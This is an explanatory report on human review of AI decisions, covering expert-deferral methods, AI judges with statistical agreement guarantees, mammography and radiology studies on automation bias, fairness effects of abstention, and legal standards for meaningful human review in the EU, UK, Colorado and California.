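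Most organisations have more than one reviewer to choose from. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study systems that choose among several experts, which may be people or larger models. In single-stage training, the system learns to answer and to defer at the same time. In two-stage training, the answering model is already fixed and the system learns only how to assign cases, which suits a deployer that bought its model from a provider and can't retrain it. Mao and colleagues developed loss functions for both settings and proved that minimising them finds a perfect assignment of cases whenever one is possible. Earlier loss functions for several experts lacked that guarantee when the penalty for choosing an expert was its error rate.

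Collecting the training data can cost more than the training. With five reviewers and 10,000 past claims, the standard method needs 50,000 human answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number by asking at most one expert about each case. Its algorithm picks an expert at random, then asks for an answer with a probability that depends on how much the assignment rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The algorithm matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. It still requires the right answer to every training case in advance, so it saves only on the experts' answers.

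An insurer's existing review records contain reviewers' answers only for claims that the system referred, so they don't show how reviewers would judge the other claims. The insurer can find out by sending reviewers a small random sample of those claims.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day, partly through fatigue, and a system trained on averages does not account for this. Mou and colleagues designed a system that uses the time and the person's recent results to decide when to defer to that person. They tested it on image labelling with three simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of real annotators. The combined accuracy of system and person rose from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

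The time of day mattered more than the annotators' recent results. Withholding all feedback on their answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because their accuracy followed the same pattern in training and testing. Feedback helped more when a simulated annotator departed from the usual pattern. An insurer could probably get much of the benefit from a schedule that sends its reviewers fewer borderline claims at the times of day when they do worst. But the system would then handle more cases with less human checking. Nobody has yet validated the method with working clinicians or moderators.

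### A guaranteed rate of agreement for AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, and they must decide which judgments to accept without asking a person. Because the cost of a wrong judgment is hard to put in dollars, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) bases the threshold for accepting judgments on a guarantee. The user chooses a target rate of agreement with people, such as 90%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.

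The procedure needs a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged, and most of the experiments used 500. It starts with a very high threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and counts how often the AI judge disagreed with the human majority on the cases above it. It then calculates how likely so few disagreements would be if the true disagreement rate were 10%. If that probability is below 10%, the threshold passes and the procedure tries a lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

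Suppose 200 of the comparisons are above some threshold and the judge disagreed with people on 12 of them. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, a count that low would occur only about 3% of the time, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, an observed rate of 8%, it would fail, because a judge with a true rate of 10% would do at least that well about 21% of the time.

Jung and colleagues also used a cascade of judges to save money. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases on which it is unsure, and GPT-4 takes what remains. If GPT-4 is unsure too, the system abstains, and a person can decide. Each judge has its own threshold. These are the results on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data:

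| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set at 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the human-judged cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the statistical test | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold equal to the target failed almost every time because GPT-4's confidence was too high. Choosing a threshold that had worked on past cases failed almost half the time, and deployers who tune a threshold on a small sample face a similar risk. The models used as judges are now old, but the test works with any model, and a better judge would mainly raise coverage.

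The guarantee is only of agreement with the majority of people, who can be wrong. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, it holds only on average and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs when the new answers came from models absent from the human-judged set.

The cases left for people were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each comparison. On average, 90% of the people agreed with the majority on cases the judges accepted, and 82% did on cases where the judges abstained. A deployer that estimates h from easy cases will therefore expect too much from its reviewers.

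### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field evidence on allocating human attention comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

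In the AI group, software gave each mammography examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read each examination, and a second read only those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the risk score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
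| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found between screenings could be chance. But the trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading wasn't much worse, meaning it led to at most 20% more such cancers. It met that aim, because any increase was at most 18% (at 95% confidence). In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group with standard double reading, or 44.3% fewer with AI.

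The referral rule explains how the number of readings could fall so much without an apparent loss in cancer detection. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. At the detection rate in their AI group, that implies roughly 50 cancers per 1,000 women in the top tenth and fewer than 1 per 1,000 among the rest. A second reading takes the same work for every woman, but it is far more likely to prevent a missed cancer in the top tenth.

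Because the trial tested them together, its results can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reader from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. The scores and marks probably contributed to the rise in sensitivity, since most women in the AI group had fewer readers than before. The results also don't show that the software could have cleared low-risk women on its own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

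### The AI or the radiologist, but rarely both

In the Swedish trial, radiologists could see the AI's score as they worked. But giving reviewers more information does not always help them do better, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the assessments against the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

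The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their estimates towards those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combined two opposite effects. AI predictions helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but misled them when the AI was uncertain. Referring low-confidence outputs to human reviewers is therefore a problem, because it gives them the kind of output that misled the radiologists.

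Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes in combining evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow makes disease twice as likely as not. The radiologist sees the shadow and arrives at odds of 2 to 1, and the AI reports 2 to 1 because of the same shadow. Someone who treats these as separate clues multiplies them and gets 4 to 1, or 80%, but the evidence supports only 67%. An insurance reviewer can make the same mistake when one smudged digit causes both the system's low confidence and their own doubt.

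The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. This adds a third option to the referral rule. They chose assignments to minimise the combined cost of errors and the radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the prediction.

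This doesn't contradict the Swedish trial, which used different software for a different task and compared complete ways of working. The X-ray experiment used past cases and an AI model first published in 2019, and its best assignment is a calculation that nobody has tried in a clinic. But it shows that h can depend on what the reviewer sees. The insurer should measure reviewers' accuracy on low-band claims with and without the system's recommendation, and use the better figure in the rule.

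### Stakes, irreversibility and novelty

A single confidence threshold makes sense only if every error costs the same. The cost of an error varies between claims, so the threshold, h − r/C, should vary too. If a mistake on a small claim costs $30, the threshold is 52%, and even the low band isn't worth a $12 review.

High stakes raise the threshold, but they don't make an ordinary reviewer more accurate than the system. Consider a house fire claim in the high band, where a wrong decision costs $50,000 and the system is right 99% of the time. Referring the claim to a reviewer who is right 92% of the time would increase the expected cost. Referring it to a senior adjuster who charges $150 and is right 99.5% of the time would save $100 on average, because the gain of 0.5 points exceeds the 0.3 points needed to cover the fee. Where the stakes are high, the insurer should refer more claims and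 put more effort into each one.

Whether an error can be undone also affects C. If an insurer wrongly refuses a customer $200 for a suitcase but pays a week later on appeal, the lasting harm is mostly the delay and the staff time. If it wrongly refuses emergency accommodation after a fire, a later payment doesn't give the family somewhere to sleep that night. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. A software team can wait to review a coding agent's changes to backed-up files until after they are made, but require approval before the agent deletes the only copy of a database or emails customers. Sorting actions this way before the agent starts also avoids relying on the agent's own confidence.

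Claims on a new product are worth referring because the insurer doesn't yet know p, and each review produces a checked answer as well as a decision. Once the insurer has enough of these answers, it can stop referring every such claim. For example, if the system's recommendation is right on 20 randomly chosen heat pump claims in a row, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the system is right on at least 86% of them, which is the threshold for letting it decide. If the system gets one of the 20 wrong, the insurer needs to review more cases before letting it decide. Even after the system starts deciding, the insurer should keep referring a few claims at random so that it can detect any decline in accuracy.

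### One threshold can widen gaps between groups

A threshold that lowers the overall error rate can leave some people further behind. Suppose the system has to translate the documents for 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims. It makes more mistakes on these claims but is also more confident about them than it should be, so fewer fall into the low band. These invented figures add up to the same totals as before:

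| Claims | Number | Error rate without review | Share referred | Error rate with the low band referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 9,000 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Translated | 1,000 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Referral lowers the error rate for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points. The error rate for customers with translated documents goes from about twice that of the others to about three times. Most of the errors on their claims come with high or middling confidence, so they never reach a reviewer.

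Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found across five image and text datasets that letting a model abstain when unsure improved average accuracy but could widen existing accuracy gaps between groups, especially where the model had learned a misleading shortcut. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the model abstained more. This can happen when a model is confidently wrong about most members of a group, because raising the confidence threshold first removes correct answers that the model was unsure about.

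Researchers have since proposed several remedies. Lee and colleagues (*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, 2021) train the model to learn features from which it can predict just as well without knowing a person's group. They proved that under this condition abstention improves performance for every group. Schreuder and Chzhen (*Classification with abstention but without disparities*, 2021) adjust an existing model's decisions, which is easier for a deployer. Their method controls how often the model abstains and equalises how often each group gets a favourable answer. Equal rates of favourable answers don't guarantee equal error rates, so the insurer would still have to check those separately.

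A simpler first step is to recalibrate confidence separately for each group, if the law allows the insurer to use that information. In the example, the system is right on 70% of the 150 translated claims in the middle band. Recalibration would set their confidence at 70%, which is below the threshold, so they would go to reviewers. Reviewing them would cost $1,800 a week and prevent 33 errors worth $6,600, so the insurer would save money while cutting the error rate on translated claims from 8.9% to 5.6%.

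Most of the remaining errors are in the high band, where the system is right on 95% of translated claims and the reviewers would be right on only 92%. Fixing those errors takes either a better model or reviewers who read the original language. Jones and colleagues tried improving the model. They trained models to be about equally accurate for each group before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group.

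## What the law requires of reviewers

For some decisions, the law determines whether a person must review a case and what that person must know. Data protection laws in Europe and California impose extra duties on decisions unless a person is meaningfully involved in making them. The EU's AI Act requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use. Colorado gives people a right to a review when a decision goes against them, and a California law lets only a clinician decide that care isn't medically necessary.

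### When a person counts as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

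If the invented insurer operated in the EU, Article 22 would probably cover every claim that its system refuses without referral, because a refusal affects the customer's rights under a contract. Sending the low band to reviewers would not change this for refusals in the high band, so the insurer would need one of the exceptions for them, and usually a qualified reviewer for any customer who objects.

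Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. They still regard a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output with no real influence on the result.

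In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, for information about her score. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores, while lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that without this interpretation applicants would have no protection, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

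The judgment matters to any deployer that buys scores from another company. Suppose the insurer buys its fraud scores and its staff refuse nearly every claim with a high one. The company that supplies the scores may then be making decisions under Article 22, even though an employee of the insurer signs each refusal. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a high rate of agreement is only a warning sign.

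The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also loosened the rules by letting organisations automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, as long as they tell people and offer human intervention.

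The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO also expects organisations to train and support reviewers.

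*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises California's three-part test for reviewers, which applies from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the software does not count as automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy regulations. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance.

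The second condition is hard to reconcile with blind review. In the UK, the DWP hides the fraud rating from the employees who decide on benefit advances. A California lender that copied this design would have reviewers who never analyse the output. The lender could argue that the software only picked which applications to check, and that a person then decided without it. That seems the better reading, but a cautious lender could have reviewers record their own opinion before looking at the score.

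### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, deciding who gets public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Handling household insurance claims isn't on the list, so these duties would not apply to the invented insurer's system.

Article 14 concerns how the provider builds the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

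- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no qualification, number of training hours or test for any of these. Support may be the most useful of the four, because even a competent reviewer with full authority can't do much with 30 seconds per case, but the Act doesn't define it.

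Neither article specifies what evidence the overseer must examine. In Allianz's Project Nemo in Australia, a person makes the payment decision using a summary that an AI agent wrote. If a European agency paid benefits this way, its staff could make decisions without ever opening an original document, even if they understood the system, knew about automation bias and had full power to override it.

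For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 adds a stricter rule. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. The benefit shrinks if they are looking at the same blurred image, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

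The EU postponed the Act's duties for deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The passage on automation bias has drawn criticism for requiring too little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, and they question whether it should regulate the risk itself. A warning in the manual might be enough to comply. They also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. Automation bias depends on the system's design and the context in which people use it. The provider controls much of the design, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system too often.

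Awareness of automation bias is only one item in Article 14, which also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A provider whose screens make overrides nearly impossible would struggle to show that they can. A ban on automation bias would also be hard to enforce, because when a reviewer approves a wrong output, an investigator can't easily tell whether the reviewer deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently.

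Enforcement is a real problem, but it doesn't justify requiring only awareness. A regulator could require deployers to measure how often reviewers catch known errors, which can be done without knowing what reviewers are thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier propose more modestly that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, with both providers and deployers accountable.

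### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates the reviewer's conduct more directly. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the deployer has designated, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

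The company that built the system has much of that information. The law therefore requires developers to tell deployers about intended uses and known limitations, and to provide instructions for human review where applicable. Developers don't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

The law covers insurance claims, jobs, housing, lending, education, healthcare and public services. It excludes content moderation and technology used for fraud prevention. A person has a right to a review only if a system materially influenced an adverse decision and they ask for one. A Colorado customer whose insurer refused a laptop claim could ask for a review. As with any appeal, claims paid in error would go unreviewed.

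The condition that reviewers not default to the system's output goes further than the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, but you can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether a reviewer meets it. The insurer's system is right on 90% of middle-band claims, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it on 90% of them, while someone who approved every output unread would agree on all of them. Over a few dozen claims, the two rates could look much the same.

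### The Attorney General's rules

Colorado's legislature left the details to the Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Law. The Department's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, was much more specific about reviewers than the law itself.

Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who didn't make the original decision and wasn't a subordinate of the person who did. If a reviewer upholds a refusal from the low band and the customer then asks for a meaningful review, the insurer would need a second reviewer who doesn't report to the first.

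The draft required reviewers to know the subject well enough for the nature of the adverse outcome and the harm it caused, so a refused house fire claim would call for more expertise than a refused suitcase claim. It also required training in accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considers, and enough of the subject for reviewers to recognise when more evidence would be worth getting.

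The draft required reviewers to have authority in practice, not just on paper. Upper management could not steer their decisions, and the deployer had to protect them from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review, but the law's definition of that technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for certain kinds of human review. A reviewer could probably still use software to translate an invoice, but not a second model that recommends a decision.

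The reviewer first had to work out what kind of review could change the result. If the system had malfunctioned, as when it misread the 7 on the laptop invoice, the deployer could correct the fault and run the decision again. If the system had lacked important information, or the case was unusual, the reviewer would look at evidence from the customer. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's system decides against renewing a lease because of past rule violations, but the data omit that investigations had cleared the tenant. Running the system again would not help, so a person has to read the tenant's evidence.

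In another example, which fits the law less well, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the credit score was below the cut-off. The draft required no review of the underlying evidence in that case. But under the law's definition, the reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence, and a working system can still apply a correct rule to an incorrect credit record. A careful deployer would at least ask whether the customer disputes the record.

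The Attorney General adopted the final version of the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that it keeps the ban on AI assistance and the August deadlines, which give deployers 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, neither of which was listed in the August definition.

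The Department revised its text between August and November, so deployers should check the August wording on independence, training, steering and retaliation against the adopted rules before basing a policy on it. Under the adopted rules, independence and expertise also matter to a separate question, whether an AI output influenced the original decision. An employer can rebut the presumption that it did with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, authority and subject expertise for an independent review.

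Staney adds that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

### What businesses objected to

The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the rules went beyond the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the Chamber's response to a revised draft from October, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary leaves out that the reviewer must also have certain information, consider primary evidence, and not default to the output. The legislature also told the Attorney General to clarify these requirements.

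The Chamber has a better case on some of the August additions. The law's definition doesn't mention independence from the original decision-maker, retaliation or a ban on automated help. The argument for adding them is that they make the written conditions work. A reviewer whose manager punishes overrides has authority only in name, and one who gets a second AI recommendation may simply follow it. This argument is convincing for retaliation but less so for a complete ban on automated help, since a second system that flags a misread date could send the reviewer back to the primary evidence.

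Businesses also objected to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, warned that once the requirements were settled, companies could have two months or less to build their programmes, including a review function with qualified and trained staff. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months, a grace period, or staged deadlines starting with the most important duties, in which it included human review. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries made the same point at the October hearing.

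The Department answered that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and use its discretion while companies adapted. Crenshaw correctly objected that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. But the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the signing of the law to May 2026, so companies have known for about seven months that they would need trained reviewers with authority and access to primary evidence, though they lacked the detail.

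The privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules instead.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado's law requires a deployer to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. The law firm Ogletree Deakins asked whether an employer with thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every one, and whether the answer would change if a tool had screened out only fifteen.

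The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of reviewing the primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

Under the draft, the deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. A law firm's commentary that Staney links to calls the adopted rules a "roadmap" on commercial reasonableness, so they presumably include some version of this guidance.

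Only people who ask get a review, which partly answers Ogletree Deakins. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims a week and 5% of those customers request a review. A careful review takes 40 minutes and costs $48, so the 50 reviews cost $2,400 a week. At $200 an error, they cover their cost if at least 24% of them correct a wrong refusal. That is plausible for cases that customers choose to contest, since online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed. The insurer would have trouble calling this commercially unreasonable, even without counting the harm to customers.

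The last factor on the list is the most open to abuse. A company that never hires or trains qualified reviewers could cite their absence as a reason not to provide reviews. The burden of proof helps a little, because the company would have to explain why it couldn't find or train any.

### Clinicians and health insurance denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

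The rule deliberately treats approvals and denials differently. Software can approve care by itself, but a clinician must decide every one of these denials, so an insurer can't set a confidence threshold above which software refuses care. This protects patients from wrongful denials by software, while the insurer bears the cost of treatments that its software wrongly approves.

A licence doesn't guarantee that the clinician reads the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, under a system that matched tests to diagnoses. Cigna disputed the description and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Denying a request for lack of medical necessity at that speed would be hard to reconcile with California's requirement to consider the patient's history,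 but a regulator would have to examine how the doctors worked as well as their credentials.

### The standards compared

| Standard | Knowledge | Training | Authority | Independence | Evidence considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | "Necessary" training | Override the output or stop the system | Two separate checks for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Not specified |
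| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Not specified | Change the decision | Not specified | All relevant data |
| UK law, with ICO guidance | Competence to go against the recommendation | Appropriate training | Go against the recommendation | Not specified | All input data and other relevant factors |
| California privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Not specified | Make or change the decision | Not specified | The output and other relevant information |
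| Colorado law | The output's use, limits, inputs and main factors | Training in conducting the review | Approve, modify or override | Not specified | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Colorado's August 2026 draft | Subject knowledge in proportion to the harm | Objectivity, the system and the subject | As in the law, without steering or retaliation | Not the original decision-maker or a subordinate, where feasible | Primary evidence, including the customer's, with no automated decision tools |
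| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Competence in the specific clinical issues | Whatever the licence requires | Sole power to deny for medical necessity | Not specified | Provider's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances |

Every standard requires reviewers to have authority, which is easy to write into a job description. Most don't require independence, although reviewers who reconsider their own refusals have an obvious reason to confirm them. An organisation that operates in several of these places could build one process around the strictest entry in each column. Its reviewers would be trained, know both the subject and the system, and read the original documents. They would not have made the first decision, and they could reverse it without penalty.

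### Oversight as cover for flawed systems

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that even well-drafted requirements of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting only those. He also found that the policies make the algorithms look safe enough to adopt. An agency that would have hesitated to let a faulty system cut off benefits may go ahead because an employee signs each decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that employee instead of the officials who chose the system.

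Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process.

Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that the check on the reviewer is rarely the only safeguard. The AI Act also imposes duties on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and a provider can't satisfy those by pointing to a human overseer. A review can also bring in facts that testing would not reveal, as with the tenant whom investigations had cleared. Without the review, that tenant would face the same algorithm and have nobody to show the evidence to.

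These replies work better for some laws than for others. In Colorado, a company that provides human review still has to give notice and explain adverse decisions. Under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations, human involvement takes a decision outside the rules for automated ones, so a company saves money by adding a person who does just enough to qualify. Green's objection is strongest there. The three-part test and the European guidelines limit the problem by requiring real analysis, but they depend on a regulator finding out what reviewers actually do. Green proposes collecting evidence before launch that the reviewers catch errors. Such evidence would be harder to fake than a job title and a training certificate, but none of the statutory standards in the table requires it.

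## Selecting, training and testing reviewers

An organisation can find out whether a reviewer is likely to catch an AI system's errors by working out what the job requires and then testing the reviewer on cases with known answers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Someone can reliably prevent a harm only if an available action would prevent it, they know about the harm and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to. Sterz and colleagues call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they define oversight as effective if and only if the person meets all four. The insurer can turn each one into something it can check:

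| Condition | How a claims reviewer could fail it | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overrides entered after the daily payment run have no effect | Override a dummy claim and see whether the payment changes |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer can't tell a burst pipe from a slow leak | Scores on claims with known answers |
| Self-control | The reviewer is too tired or bored to read the invoice | Scores early and late in a shift |
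| Fitting intentions | The reviewer earns a bonus for low payouts | Pay, targets, and whether the reviewer's mistakes mostly favour the insurer |

Some of these failures have little to do with the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must choose the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness, two duties that can conflict. They also warn that accountability can backfire, since a reviewer may accept a wrong output to avoid writing a report that only overrides require. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work may make the right intentions more likely, so careful hiring won't fully make up for a badly designed job.

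Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet their four conditions, not as a fifth condition. They also leave "sufficient" knowledge vague on purpose, since the amount needed differs between settings. That is reasonable in a general definition, but the insurer has to decide whether a particular applicant knows enough, so it needs a test.

### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

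The simplest way to select reviewers is to hire experienced people. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether experience helps when the AI is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

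| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez points out that the AI in the study made errors far more often than real systems do and that the readings had no consequences for patients, so the figures don't estimate the harm in routine screening.

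A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), measured how much AI predictions improved or worsened the chest X-ray assessments of 140 radiologists. The effect varied widely between individuals, but years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools were poor predictors of who would benefit, whether taken separately or together.

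The two results are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy when the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues averaged over all the advice, most of which was close to right. In Yu's data, about 176,000 AI predictions were within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale, and only 371 were off by more than 80. When the advice was wrong in Dratsch's mammogram study, the most experienced group's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher than the least experienced group's. If 30% of the advice is wrong, as in that experiment, this adds 7.7 percentage points to the gap in overall accuracy. If 1% is wrong, it adds 0.3, which would be very hard to detect.

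Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually more accurate with it too. Measured skill is therefore a better basis for selection than years in the job. The AI's 371 very wrong predictions raised the radiologists' average error by about 17 points.

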